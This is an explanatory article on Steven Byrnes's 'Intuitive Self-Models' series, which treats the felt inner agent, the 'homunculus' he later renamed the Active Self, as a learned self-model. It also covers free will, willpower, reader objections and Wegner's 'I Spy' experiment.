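# Steven Byrnes's "homunculus" (the Active Self): the felt inner agent as a learned self-model

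## The post and the idea of a learned self-model

The Active Self is Steven Byrnes's name for the agent that most people feel inside themselves, the one that wants things, makes decisions and exercises free will. Byrnes argues that this agent is a concept the brain learns much as it learns the concepts of a truck or a shoe, because it helps predict what the person will think and do next. In his account, nothing in the brain corresponds to the core of this concept.

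Byrnes works on AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing his work in *Practically-A-Book Review*, calls him a physicist, AI researcher and amateur neuroscientist who writes on the forum LessWrong. In his wider project, described in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, models the world and makes plans. A steering subsystem trains it.

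Byrnes makes his argument about the inner agent in *Intuitive Self-Models*, an eight-post series from 2024. The series tries to explain consciousness, free will, hypnotism, enlightenment, hallucinations and weakness of will, starting from the idea that a brain that learns to predict its inputs ends up modeling itself. The first post introduces the basic ideas, and the second covers conscious awareness. The third, *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, introduces the inner agent and was titled "The homunculus" until January 2026. The next four posts cover trance, dissociative identity disorder, the "awakening" that some meditators report, and hearing voices, all of which change the usual picture of the self. In the last, *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes tries to describe motivation and willpower without any inner agent. He has continued to edit the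 series, most recently in July 2026.

### Prediction and the spinning dancer

Byrnes assumes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the thalamus beneath it together run a learning algorithm. The algorithm predicts the next sensory input and, when a prediction is wrong, adjusts to reduce future errors. Researchers call this predictive or self-supervised learning. It produces generative models, each of which predicts the signals the brain would receive if the world were in a given state. For example, if a dancer of a certain shape is turning a certain way, one patch of the retina should be dark and another bright.

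Perception works back from the signals to the state. The brain searches its stock of models for one that fits the incoming data and is also plausible in advance. In the notation of probability theory,

P(model | signals) ∝ P(signals | model) × P(model).

The left side is how credible a model is once the signals are in. On the right, the first factor is how well the model predicts those signals, and the second is its "prior", or how plausible it was beforehand. Byrnes does not say whether the brain computes this literally or reaches a similar result by other means. He declines to pursue the question and asks others not to pursue it either, because he thinks nobody should build brain-like AGI (a general AI whose learning and motivation run on algorithms similar to the brain's) before people know how to use it safely.

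His standard example is the Spinning Dancer, an animated silhouette of a woman turning on one leg. A silhouette gives almost no cues about depth, so "she is turning clockwise" and "she is turning counterclockwise" predict the picture about equally well, and neither is much more plausible in advance. The viewer sees one or the other, and some people can make her switch. Byrnes sees her turn only clockwise when he looks straight at her. A reader asked whether the brain in effect climbs to the nearer of two probability peaks without tracking the whole distribution. Byrnes agreed, adding that the cortex can represent rival possibilities only within a small region and for a fraction of a second. The viewer experiences the winning model, the turning woman, rather than the pattern of light on the retina.

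Byrnes wants to treat unusual states of mind the same way. Someone who feels an inner agent and a meditator who feels none may have settled on different models of similar data. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because a trance changes what people do as well as what they perceive, and it is less clear what corresponds to the flickering picture.

### Models that work without matching

The screen shows a flat pattern of changing pixels, and nothing on it turns in three dimensions, so both directions in which the dancer seems to spin are wrong descriptions of it. Byrnes calls a model "veridical" to the extent that its parts correspond to parts of the thing it models, so we always have to specify what a model is veridical of. His intuitive model of his sock is a fairly veridical model of a sock. His concept of mergesort, a standard procedure for sorting lists, doesn't match any particular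 atoms, but it is a veridical model of an algorithm.

One reader of the first post pointed out that the artist had probably rendered the silhouette from a three-dimensional figure, in which case one direction would be correct. Byrnes answered that he had meant the thing the viewer is looking at, which is a screen. He prefers "veridical" to "accurate" because it sounds less like praise and pushes people to name the thing modeled. Another reader enlarged the animation and found that the dancer's foot passes slightly higher on its way right than on its way left, which favors clockwise if the viewer is above the floor, as viewers usually are. Byrnes confirmed the observation but did not agree that it makes clockwise more veridical. He replied that the foot gives clockwise a stronger prior, but the screen is still flat. How compelling a model is to the brain that uses it is separate from how well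 the model matches its object, and much of the later case against the inner agent relies on this distinction.

A model can predict well without matching the thing it models. Byrnes still has the intuition that the moon follows him at night, and a person with that intuition will look for the moon in the right place. He adapts a similar case about the mind from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991). If someone takes 0.4 seconds to say "smile", the listener's cortex cannot make out the sound for about the first 0.15 seconds, and several candidate models are weakly active. By about 0.3 seconds, it has settled on "smile". But when asked a moment later, the listener remembers hearing the start of "smile", then its middle, then its end.

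The intuitive self-model merges two histories into a single stream of experience. The first is the sequence of models active in the cortex from moment to moment, and the second is the brain's best guess, made with slight hindsight, about what happened in the outside world. Because the self-model merges them, the question of what the listener was "really" experiencing at 0.1 seconds has no single answer. Over several seconds the merger is an excellent approximation, and the error almost never shows up in everyday life.

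### Why a predictor would model itself

Byrnes argues that a brain that predicts sights and sounds will also model its own thinking, because the cortex learns to anticipate its own concepts in the same way as it anticipates raw sensations. For example, a baby who often sees cars learns a "car" concept that predicts how cars look and move. She then learns to predict when that concept is about to become active, such as when she looks at a street.

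A purely passive observer would need no further model, since "car" would become active only because of something in the sensory stream. But an agent may also think of cars because a drive suddenly seems like a good idea, or because cars make it anxious. Facts about streets don't predict those thoughts, so predicting them requires a model of what is going on in the agent's own head. Byrnes concludes that any system that acts on its own initiative and runs a general predictive learning algorithm is under pressure to model itself. When a reader asked about invertebrates, Byrnes answered that octopuses plausibly meet both conditions, but that an incentive to build a self-model does not show that an animal has built one. Another reader doubted that the incentive alone could produce human-like self-awareness, and suspected that it also takes brain programming peculiar to clever social animals.

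A sharper objection came from a reader who accepted the account of perception but did not follow this step. Predicting the "car" concept from the sight of a street is useful because real cars, with their noise and movement, tend to follow. The reader asked what the brain gains by predicting the concept when anxiety activates it and no car follows.

One reply in the discussion was that no gain is needed. If cortical circuits learn to predict their inputs by default, a cluster of neurons cannot distinguish activity that began in the eye from activity that began elsewhere in the brain. Under the second post, someone asked what observations could teach a brain about its thoughts. Byrnes answered that he is sometimes thinking about pencils and sometimes not, and that when he is, he is more likely to talk about pencils, look at them and pick one up. Those actions affect what he senses, so a brain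 that tracks whether "pencil" is active will predict its sensory inputs better than one that does not.

That answers the objection fairly well, and it covers the anxious case too. Worrying about cars changes what a person says and where they look, even though it brings no car into view. But the answer leaves open how the brain gets this information. Another reader asked whether the learning algorithm receives the current thought directly as an input or must infer it from its effects on behavior. Byrnes left the question out of the series, partly because he does not know the full answer and partly because a good answer might help people build dangerous AI.

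### A thought, and the thought of having it

A self-modeling brain could learn that its cortex cannot do much at once. For example, nobody reads insurance documents and ponders the meaning of life in the same instant. In *[Intuitive self-models] 2. Conscious Awareness* Byrnes proposes that the brain represents this limit as a container, "awareness", which can hold any thought but only about one at a time.

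From this he draws a distinction, which he uses throughout the series, between a thought X and S(X), the self-reflective thought of X being within awareness. When a student doing homework thinks "What's the square root of 121?", the thought is about arithmetic. "I'm focusing on my homework" is S(homework), which also includes the student. The student can't fully hold both thoughts at once, because turning to the second means leaving the first for a moment. When a reader described S(apple) as the thought of the thought of an apple, Byrnes corrected this to something closer to the thought of the apple being on one's mind.

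The distinction matters because the two thoughts can differ in valence. Byrnes uses this word, in a sense he calls idiosyncratic, for the brain's ongoing evaluation of whatever thought is active. A thought with positive valence is motivating, so it tends to persist and lead to action, while a thought with negative valence is demotivating. Thoughts acquire valence partly from innate drives and partly from other thoughts. If one thought regularly calls up another, some of the second thought's valence spreads to the first through what machine-learning researchers call temporal-difference learning.

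Thinking about arithmetic mostly brings up more arithmetic, while S(homework) brings up other thoughts about oneself, such as that people may notice the effort or that a New Year's resolution is holding. A student can therefore find the problems tedious but like the idea of working on them. Valence also spreads between the two, because each readily brings the other to mind. Pride attached to S(homework) makes the problems somewhat easier to face, and a strong enough dislike of the problems can spoil the pride.

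### A concept beside "Taylor Swift"

Machine-learning researchers distinguish a learning algorithm from the trained model it produces. Byrnes applies the same distinction to the brain. In his view, evolution supplied the learning algorithms, and the cortex starts without concepts and acquires them through a lifetime of experience. He places the Active Self among these learned concepts. In *The Active Self*, he compares its role in the brain's innate machinery to that of the concepts "Taylor Swift" or "lithium ion battery", and calls that role "rather incidental".

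The comparison is about where the self-model comes from and what depends on it, not how often it is used. A person may go weeks without thinking of lithium batteries, whereas the usual self-model, by Byrnes's estimate, has made hundreds of millions of correct predictions over a lifetime. The cortex would run the same learning algorithm if it had never formed this self-model, just as it would in a person who had never heard of the singer.

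Byrnes thinks neuroscientists often miss this. He suspects that when they sort brain processes into "top-down" and "bottom-up", they are usually asking, without realizing it, whether the inner agent seems to have caused the process. He thinks the fundamental division is instead between voluntary and involuntary actions. This division depends on valence and belongs to the brain's built-in reinforcement learning. Byrnes asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and the claim depends on his broader theory of the brain.

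### From homunculus to Active Self

"Homunculus" means "little person", and Byrnes took the word from Dennett. Dennett's imaginary homunculus is mainly a spectator, watching the stream of consciousness as if on a screen in an inner theater. Byrnes meant an agent that causes thoughts and actions. In 2024 he illustrated it with a scene from the film *Men in Black*, in which a man's face swings open to reveal a tiny alien working the controls. He knew of the difference at the time, but judged that he and Dennett were describing the same figure and that its watching was incidental.

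By January 2026 Byrnes had replaced "homunculus" with "Active Self", which commits him to less. In the changelog to *The Active Self*, he writes that he had underrated how much people's conceptions of themselves vary, and that "homunculus" has connotations that seem wrong to some of them. Several readers had objected, including one who did not recognize the description at all. He added that he should have coined his own term from the start, since he had never used "homunculus" quite as Dennett did. His core definition is still an entity that seems to act unpredictably of its own accord and to steer toward what it wants.

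### Explaining the reports

Byrnes limits the series to explaining why people describe the self and free will as they do, which he regards as an ordinary scientific question. When people describe their inner lives, they move their jaws and tongues, and those movements have physical causes that lead back through motor neurons into the cortex. Something in that chain must therefore explain why people give these descriptions and not others. Philosophers call one part of this task the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people say consciousness is so hard to explain.

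Byrnes leaves the question of what consciousness and free will really are to philosophers, but he thinks that explaining what people say about them bears on it. If someone asks the color of his wristwatch and he answers honestly, the watch is one of the causes of his answer. Likewise, if free will exists, it should be one of the causes of what people say about it. He acknowledges that the philosopher David Chalmers has offered counterarguments, and he does not try to settle the dispute. One of his readers, a philosopher, objected that dividing up concepts to fit the evidence, as Byrnes does, is ordinary work in the philosophy of mind. Byrnes agreed and rewrote the passage that had suggested otherwise.

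Byrnes shows no such restraint about the Active Self. He denies outright that anything in the world corresponds to its core, an agent whose choices have no upstream cause. This rules out one popular idea of free will, but leaves open whether people are free in some sense that does not require such an agent.

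## Why the brain's model includes an inner agent with free will

A predictive learning algorithm learns what leads to what, so it is strange that one would come up with an agent that has no cause. In *The Active Self*, Byrnes traces this idea to how the brain handles things it cannot predict.

### Surprises that matter

Someone who turns a rock over in their hands soon stops being surprised by it, because the brain's generative models learn to predict its look and feel almost perfectly. No model can predict each speck of television static, but the viewer soon stops paying attention to the specks, and the models then make no predictions about them. The models still predict the overall look of the screen, so nothing important comes as a surprise.

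Neither solution works for a live mouse, because it holds the viewer's attention and nobody can predict its movements in detail. At best, the brain can learn how mice usually behave and expect to be a little surprised all the time.

Byrnes proposes that the brain generalizes this expectation into the concept of a thing that, by its own nature, keeps doing important and unpredictable things. He calls this concept "vitalistic force", after vitalism, the old doctrine that living things run on a special life force, though he does not claim to use the term as the vitalists did. People apply the concept to animals, other people, cartoon characters and machines that seem alive. They can also use it to explain new and puzzling events, as the ancient Greeks did when they attributed lightning to Zeus.

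### How a feeling becomes a property

Byrnes describes surprise as a signal from inside the observer's body, probably a mixture of physiological arousal and noticeable prediction error. It nevertheless seems to belong to the mouse, and he explains this by comparing it with color. A person looking at a white shirt experiences whiteness as a property of the shirt, not as a belief about it. Evaluations work the same way. If the thought of capitalism always brings up a bad feeling, a person will say that capitalism is bad, as though badness were a property of capitalism itself.

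This is the mind projection fallacy, and Byrnes thinks a predictive algorithm will naturally commit it, because the algorithm has to predict signals from inside the body as well as from the eyes and ears. If thinking about capitalism comes with a bad feeling, "capitalism is bad" is a simple model that predicts the feeling well. "The mouse is surprising" does the same for surprise.

But people do not project every sensation. If someone shines a red flashlight on the white shirt, the shirt's owner sees red but still takes the shirt to be white, because the flashlight explains the red. Similarly, a complicated clockwork device may surprise a person watching it, but it still seems inanimate because the person attributes the surprise to not knowing how the gears fit together. Byrnes suggests watching animations of the molecular machinery in a cell, then trying to picture a worm as a vast number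 of these tiny machines. The worm then feels different, and he thinks much of the difference comes from the loss of vitalistic force.

Vitalistic force is therefore more specific than surprise. A thing seems to have this force when it seems unpredictable by nature, no matter how much one learns about it.

### Geiger counters and cartoons

Byrnes argues that nothing in the world matches this intuition, not even the most obvious candidate, quantum randomness, which many physicists regard as a real feature of nature and not a gap in our knowledge. He gives two examples to show that the intuition doesn't depend on real unpredictability. The clicks of a Geiger counter are intrinsically unpredictable according to physics, yet to him they sound like the workings of a mere mechanism. Homer Simpson seems full of life in a rerun, even though the recording plays out the same way every time.

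Byrnes accepts that true randomness may exist, but argues that it correlates so little with vitalistic force that we should treat the two as unrelated. The examples report how things feel to one person, though few cartoon viewers will disagree about Homer. Byrnes uses them only to show that the feeling is a poor detector of physical randomness, and they do show that.

### Unpredictable means and predictable ends

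Watching someone drink coffee, we can't predict exactly how they will move their arm toward the mug, but we can predict that they will end up taking a sip. Byrnes thinks the brain learns this pattern too, and that it underlies the intuition of wanting. In his definition, X seems to want Y when two conditions hold:

1. X has vitalistic force, so its actions seem unpredictable by nature.
2. Those actions nevertheless tend to result in Y, and we can predict that they will.

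A thermostat meets only the second condition. As one reader pointed out, it reliably keeps a room at a set temperature but is too simple to surprise anyone. The reader suggested that a slightly more complicated system could meet both conditions by keeping the temperature within a range while letting it vary chaotically inside that range. Raindrops and television static are unpredictable in detail but don't work toward any result.

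In everyday life, the intuitions of vitalistic force and wanting nearly always occur together, so people who see vitalistic force tend to assume wanting as well. Byrnes suggested a person having a seizure as an exception. He also considered a drunk wandering at random, but doubted that this counted, since the drunk still wants to stay upright.

Byrnes relates wanting to an idea from the AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2022), in *Vingean Agency*. Demski imagines that Alice knows everything Bob knows and more. Bob can't predict what she will do, but if he knows her goal, he can expect her to pursue it at least as well as he could. He can understand her purely as something that pushes toward a goal. Demski calls this Vingean agency, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself. It vanishes if Bob comes to understand more than Alice does.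 For example, Demski knows how ants find the food in his house, so from his perspective they have little Vingean agency, though he usually finds it easier to think simply that ants find the food. Another forum post, *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, makes a similar point about video games, where computer-controlled characters seem less like agents as the player learns to predict them.

On these accounts, agency depends on the observer, though it can still be real. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, published in May 2026, Byrnes considers a comparison with temperature, a useful concept for observers who cannot track every particle. But intuitively, the coffee drinker's wanting seems to be a fact about her alone, one that would remain however much we learned about her brain.

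### Turning the concepts inward

Byrnes explains how these two ideas produce an inner agent by imagining a toddler who has learned them from watching people and animals, and who now observes her own mind. Sometimes she has a motivating thought, meaning one with positive valence. In Byrnes's theory, this automatically starts a search for ways to make the thought come true. If the search finds a good plan, she is likely to carry it out.

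She cannot predict which ideas the search will produce, so each one slightly surprises her, but she can often predict where they will lead. If she likes the thought of a cookie on a high shelf, she may not know whether she will think of fetching a chair or asking her father, but she has good reason to expect that she will try to get the cookie.

Her own mind thus shows the same pattern as the coffee drinker, with important and unpredictable steps toward a predictable result. The brain applies its existing model of this pattern and represents the mind as containing the Active Self, something that has vitalistic force and wants things. The derivation doesn't establish that there is only one such entity. Byrnes describes the usual self-model as having only one because most people in his culture see themselves that way.

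Byrnes has the toddler learn about others first because his limited reading on child development suggests that children do. He doesn't think much depends on the order. Some theorists believe that people can model themselves only because they evolved or learned to model others, and he tentatively cites the neuroscientists Michael Graziano and Sabine Kastner (2011) as an example. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, they proposed that the brain uses the same machinery to compute information about other people's awareness and about its own. Byrnes is mildly skeptical that self-modeling has to come from modeling others, and he finds it quite plausible that a child could learn about her own mind first.

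Graziano's own later work makes this more plausible. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, argue that a brain controls its attention better if it has a simplified model of attention, which would be useful even to an animal living alone. *Consciousness in Solitude* criticizes a theory that says consciousness requires a rich social environment, because the theory would restrict consciousness to social animals with sophisticated brains and is hard to reconcile with evolution. Both papers are about awareness, so they support Byrnes's view of the will only by analogy. His derivation should work in either order, as long as a child's own planning surprises her enough for her to learn the pattern.

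### Why a mechanism seems to rule out free will

Many people find it hard to accept that a step-by-step mechanism could fully determine their decisions. Byrnes explains this resistance by the content of the self-model:

1. In the usual self-model, the Active Self causes a person's decisions. Because the Active Self is unpredictable by nature, nothing further upstream determines what it chooses.
2. A mechanism that produced those decisions would determine them from upstream. This is so whether we describe it as the laws of physics, the steps of an algorithm or the activity of neurons.
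3. A person therefore cannot imagine the Active Self and such a mechanism together without contradiction.

Byrnes compares the attempt to imagining a square circle. The first premise depends on the difference between something that is unpredictable by nature and something we merely fail to predict, which he likens to the difference between "transparent" and "of unknown color". Investigation can reveal an unknown color, but a transparent object has no color to find. Similarly, someone who sees the Active Self as unpredictable by nature does not expect science to find the causes of its choices. Because the usual self-model has successfully predicted their thoughts and actions all their life, they are more likely to reject the mechanism than the agent.

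Strictly, the self-model excludes only causes that fully determine the outcome. People readily accept that hunger makes them want food. But in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes argues that even a partial cause seems to take away some freedom, and a more reliable one seems to take away more. He asks readers to suppose that they want lunch because an empty stomach has released the hormone ghrelin, which acts on neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. They may feel that the hormone is controlling them like a puppet. He then suggests that their love of truth and justice depends on other neurons in the hypothalamus, perhaps a centimeter or two away, which affect motivation in much the same way. Many people would find this insulting, although the neuroscience makes it no stranger than the hunger example.

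An experiment in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* bears on whether people find the combination unimaginable. The researchers described an advanced brain-imaging technology to participants, whose responses matched neither of two predictions that follow if ordinary people believe in a self that transcends the brain. The first is that most would say nobody could develop such a technology without missing part of what that self thinks and decides. The second is that most would say the technology, if it existed, would rule out free will and responsibility.

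This counts against the claim that most people think free will contradicts the idea that science can read the brain. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, in which people merely find the two hard to reconcile. Because a scanner only reads decisions, people could still picture an inner agent making them. Byrnes also maintains that people who think they settled the question of free will long ago still rely on the old intuitions when they talk about their motives. Survey answers may not reveal this habit, but defending his claim this way also makes it harder to test.

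### Determinism that runs through the decision

When people ask Byrnes about free will, he usually gives a different, compatibilist argument, according to which free will and determinism can both be true. He claims that the only reliable way to find out what a process as complex as human decision-making will produce is to run it. He therefore considers it misleading to say that the laws of physics predict that a person will take a certain action. In his view, they predict that the person will think it over, weigh their goals and whims, and then decide, so deciding is part of the deterministic process. If the person had decided otherwise, physics would have predicted that decision.

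In a footnote added in June 2026, Byrnes says that he had probably already read versions of this argument by Dennett, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others.

Byrnes originally supported the first step with Rice's theorem. A reader with a doctorate in programming languages objected that the theorem shows only that any program meant to check whether other programs have a given behavioral property will fail on at least one of them. It doesn't show that most programs are hard to predict, or that a particular mouse would be hard to predict over the next day. Byrnes removed the reference, though the reader agreed with him that algorithms like those in the brain probably have no magic shortcut. His remaining argument is that if there were a much easier way to reach the same decisions, the brain would use it. He adds that some choices are still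 easy to predict. For instance, he is very confident that his readers won't stab themselves in the eye with a pen. But he thinks intuitions about free will matter mainly when circumstances leave the choice open.

According to compatibilism, decisions could be both determined and a person's own. The self-model argument explains why this feels wrong even to someone who cannot find a flaw in the compatibilist argument. A philosopher could accept this explanation and still reject compatibilism, since true and false beliefs can both have psychological explanations.

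### Whether surprise explains the sense of life

One reader doubted that projected surprise could explain why animals seem alive. The reader would never have predicted the feeling that a living thing has a life force from knowing only that the brain treats surprise as a property of objects. The reader also objected that calling this feeling "vitalistic force" was a "mysterious answer", a forum term for a label that passes as an explanation but doesn't help anyone predict anything.

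Byrnes replied by comparing concepts such as vitality and agency to the concept "cold". Certain nerve endings respond to cold, and the brain develops the concept mainly to help predict their signals. The concept later picks up many associations, so people talk about cold personalities and the Cold War, but the signals remain at its center. He likewise regards intrinsic unpredictability as the center of vitality and agency, without claiming that it is all they contain.

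The reader answered that the same account would fit "heat" just as well. A full explanation should let someone recognize the concept even if a made-up word replaced its name. Byrnes said the rest of the meaning comes from what the brain learns to connect with cold, such as shivering and ice, and the reader largely agreed. But a similar list is harder to make for vitalistic force, because the feeling of life is the connection in dispute.

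Byrnes also denied that he had only offered a label. He argued that someone who understood how predictive algorithms work and what environment people live in could work out that people would project surprise onto animals, cartoon characters and parts of their own minds. He admitted that this isn't really a prediction, since we already know which intuitions people have.

The reader proposed instead that people understand animals through a ready-made template for minds, which includes goals, emotions, memories and beliefs. Byrnes had described watching a vet put down his dog and feeling that a life force had gone, not merely that the body had become predictable. The reader suggested that Byrnes's whole model of the dog's mind had suddenly stopped being useful. Byrnes replied that people who see a cockroach run across the floor think of it as alive and trying to get somewhere, but probably do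 not credit it with emotions or beliefs. He concluded that vitalistic force and wanting are basic and that the rest is optional.

The reader accepted that memory and beliefs are optional, and that surprising means with predictable ends could explain a sense of agency. But the feeling of a life force still seemed to the reader to involve something more, like a soul. Byrnes has not shown how surprise produces that feeling. As the reader had already acknowledged, this gap matters less for his account of free will, because that account requires only that the Active Self seem inherently unpredictable.

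### Whether explaining the intuition refutes it

Another reader accused Byrnes of confusing reduction with elimination. Physics can describe an airplane wing as a collection of particles, but wings still exist, at least as a good approximation, and vitality might be real in the same sense. The reader also questioned the connection between vitality and unpredictability, since gambling machines are unpredictable but don't seem alive, and an ox plowing a furrow is alive but fairly predictable.

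Byrnes could treat the gambling machine like the clockwork device and say that gamblers attribute their surprise to the hidden mechanism. But he gives no rule for when people will explain surprise away and when they will project it. He says only that the more plausible model sometimes includes vitalistic force and sometimes does not, so his theory fits either reaction to the machine.

The point about wings also has some merit. Byrnes writes that the intuition corresponds to nothing in the real world, but people mostly apply it to animals and other people, so it does correlate with being alive. His claim is more convincing as a claim about what the intuition represents. A mouse is alive because of how its cells work, and this does not make it unpredictable to every possible observer.

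The same reader pointed out that physics may not be deterministic. If it isn't, some events are inherently unpredictable, and they might support a version of libertarian free will, the view that a person could have chosen otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. This kind of free will would require only a brain that combines chance with self-control, not a soul. An algorithm can include random steps, so describing the brain as an algorithm doesn't rule this out. The Geiger counter example shows that our intuitions don't reliably detect randomness, but it doesn't settle whether human decisions involve any.

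Finally, the reader argued that showing how a feeling of free will could arise as an illusion does not prove that it is one. A proof would also have to rule out explanations in which the feeling is accurate. The reader was objecting to Yudkowsky's account of free will, but the objection applies equally to Byrnes's. It is logically correct, but how a belief arose still affects how much weight it deserves. If surprise and planning would lead a brain to model an uncaused agent whether or not it contained one, then feeling like such an agent is not evidence that one exists.

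## What the inner agent is credited with, and how it varies between people

People feel an uncaused agent at work inside them whenever they act on purpose, even if no such agent exists. Byrnes attributes this feeling to two thoughts that occur a fraction of a second apart.

### An intention, then an act

When someone decides to wiggle their fingers, they may think of how the movement will look and feel. Byrnes is interested in a different thought, the action program itself, meaning the commands to muscles or attention that would carry out the movement. He calls this A. In his theory, an action program runs as soon as it is active with positive valence. S(A) is the thought of oneself having that program in mind, and a deliberate act has two steps:

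1. S(A) comes to mind with positive valence, so the person finds the thought of doing A motivating.
2. S(A) brings A to mind and passes on some of its valence. If A's overall valence is positive, the fingers move.

Byrnes identifies S(A) with what people usually call an intention. When someone blurts something out or acts on reflex, A occurs without S(A) before it. He finds by introspection that S(A) precedes A in deliberate acts, and he cites a meditation teacher who describes noticing the intention to move a foot before the foot moves. He adds that people tend to act deliberately when the act suits their self-image, which fits his account because self-image affects S(A) more than A. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from reflection on experience rather than experiments.

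A brain that goes through this sequence all day will learn to expect it. In *The Active Self*, Byrnes writes that people with the usual self-model attribute both steps to the Active Self. To them, S(A) has positive valence because the Active Self wants A, and A happens because the Active Self does it. Byrnes himself explains both steps by valence.

### Cold showers and cigarettes

The two thoughts can differ in valence. Someone may sincerely intend to step into an ice-cold shower and find, when they reach it, that they can't. S(A) has positive valence and makes A more appealing, but the cold keeps A's total valence negative. The person feels that they wanted to do it and failed.

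Byrnes's other example reverses the valences. A person trying to quit smoking remembers a cigarette at the bottom of their father's bag. Smoking appeals to them, but the thought of themselves smoking does not. They empty the bag, take the cigarette and put everything back. Afterward they may say they did it "unthinkingly", even though the plan took several steps and some foresight. Byrnes suggests "unreflectively" instead, since S(cigarette) never came to mind. The theft wasn't an accident, but the person wouldn't call it an exercise of free will.

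This case is awkward for Byrnes, who says that the Active Self seems to want any X for which S(X) has positive valence. Fetching the cigarette involved unpredictable steps toward a predictable end, which is the pattern he says produces the intuition of wanting. He admits that his rule may be too simple. Alternatively, the rule may describe the self-model correctly, and people may make awkward cases fit it with phrases such as "I wasn't myself for a moment".

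Byrnes focuses on S(X) partly because of what he calls a refrigerator-light illusion. Anyone who opens a refrigerator to check the light finds it on, because opening the door turns it on. Similarly, when a person notices that they want X, this brings S(X) to mind. If S(X) has negative valence, planning for X starts to feel bad and stops. People can therefore observe themselves wanting X only if they don't mind seeing themselves want it.

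### Desires and urges

Psychologists call a motive ego-syntonic if a person accepts it as their own and ego-dystonic if it feels like an intrusion. Byrnes explains the difference by what the Active Self seems to do, which is mainly to make plans to get what it wants. If someone keeps making plans to go bungee jumping, they conclude that they want to. If they try hard not to scratch an itch and scratch it anyway, they blame an urge. "I am beset by anger sometimes" suggests the speaker has some aim of not being angry, while "I become angry sometimes" does not.

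Sustained planning usually requires S(X) to have positive valence, so the motives that people accept as their own tend to reflect well on them. Byrnes used to attribute this to motivated reasoning, because people like to think their faults come from outside. He now thinks that the brain treats planning as evidence of what the Active Self wants. He concedes that the two explanations make nearly the same predictions. The newer one may fit better when a tired person says "Screw being 'my best self'" and goes to bed, because that person accepts an unflattering desire as their own.

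A reader objected that the account seemed circular. The valence of S(X) appears to depend on what the Active Self wants. Its wants depend on which goals receive sophisticated planning, and those are the goals for which S(X) has positive valence. The reader agreed that such a loop might exist, but said it would not explain why people usually end up with socially approved wants.

Byrnes's theory can avoid the circle if the inferred want comes last. Innate drives and associations determine the valence of S(X), this valence affects planning, and the brain then infers a want from the planning. The belief that one wants X may affect later valence, but the process can start without it. Byrnes had also told the same reader that thoughts about oneself readily bring up what other people would think. He believes that people have a strong innate drive to be liked and admired by those they like. This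 drive doesn't necessarily make people kind; his example is a bully who takes pride in impressing his friends.

The same reader raised the harder problem that unwelcome urges sometimes lead to fairly sophisticated planning, especially when people hide their motives from themselves. Byrnes expects exceptions to his rule mainly among quick, simple plans, so he would have difficulty explaining someone who arranges their week around a habit they are ashamed of.

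### Getting out of bed without an inner agent

If the Active Self does not cause anything, Byrnes needs another way to explain everyday motivation. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, he allows himself to say that the idea of going to the zoo has positive valence, but not that he wants to go, because "I want" reintroduces the inner agent as a cause. He still accepts sentences like "I want to go" as descriptions of how things seem.

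That leaves thoughts, their valence and the associations between them. The idea of driving to the beach may appeal to someone until it brings the traffic to mind, and then they stay home.

Byrnes's main example is a person who says they want to get out of bed but can't, because the pillow is so soft. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own resolve. Thoughts of oneself getting up and thoughts of the pillow both have positive valence, and each makes its own outcome more likely. In his account, nothing else is involved. But only the thoughts of getting up are self-reflective, so a person with the usual self-model feels that they want to get up and that the comfort of the pillow is an outside force holding them back.

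Both kinds of thought can also lead to planning, and the person may switch between them. They might promise themselves a caffe mocha at the train station if they leave early, or look for reasons why five more minutes in bed would do no harm. Byrnes thinks the desire to get up has an advantage here, because the most powerful plans take one's own mind into account. A smoker trying to quit might plan to visit a friend's house so that the smell of smoke will break their resolve. But to make this plan, they have to picture themselves giving in, and that unpleasant thought may end the planning. A person planning to get up doesn't have this problem.

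Willpower, in this account, is the simplest of these plans. The person keeps the thought of themselves getting up so firmly in mind that thoughts of the pillow cannot intrude. To explain why this often fails, Byrnes proposes an innate drive against controlling one's attention, so that the harder a person holds on to a thought, the more unpleasant it becomes. He argues that the drive makes evolutionary sense because stray thoughts are sometimes useful and concentration blocks them. He rejects the idea that the drive saves energy, because the whole brain runs on about 20 watts and hard thinking would change that by a small fraction at most.

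Byrnes doesn't think anyone has tested for the brain signal that this drive would require, so his explanation of why willpower fails rests on a plausible guess. The rest of the account mostly redescribes familiar experiences. His account shows that we can describe a struggle with oneself without an inner agent, but it doesn't show that the brain works that way.

### Wegner and the feeling of having done it

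The psychologist Daniel Wegner also argued that people infer their own agency. In his theory of apparent mental causation, as *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* summarizes it, people feel they caused an action only when a thought comes before the action and matches it, and there is no other plausible cause.

*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (Shepherd, 2015) describes the best-known experiment, Wegner and Wheatley's "I Spy", published in 1999. A participant and a secret accomplice of the researchers sat facing each other, with their hands on a board on top of a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor around a screen full of objects. Through headphones, the participant heard words naming some of the objects, and music that signaled when to stop. On some trials the accomplice controlled where the cursor stopped. The participant then rated the stop from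 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

When the accomplice did not interfere, the average rating was 56. When the accomplice forced the stop, it was 44 if participants had heard the object's name 30 seconds earlier, and 60 if they had heard it 5 seconds earlier. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that a well-timed thought can make people feel they willed something they did not do.

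Mylopoulos (2015), in *Conscious intention*, objects that a rating of 60 is barely past the midpoint between allowing a stop and intending it. Participants may have been unsure who had stopped the cursor. Their ratings averaged only 56 even for stops that the accomplice left to them, which supports this reading. The experiment does show that the timing of a thought affects how people judge their own part in an ambiguous event, but this is a much weaker result.

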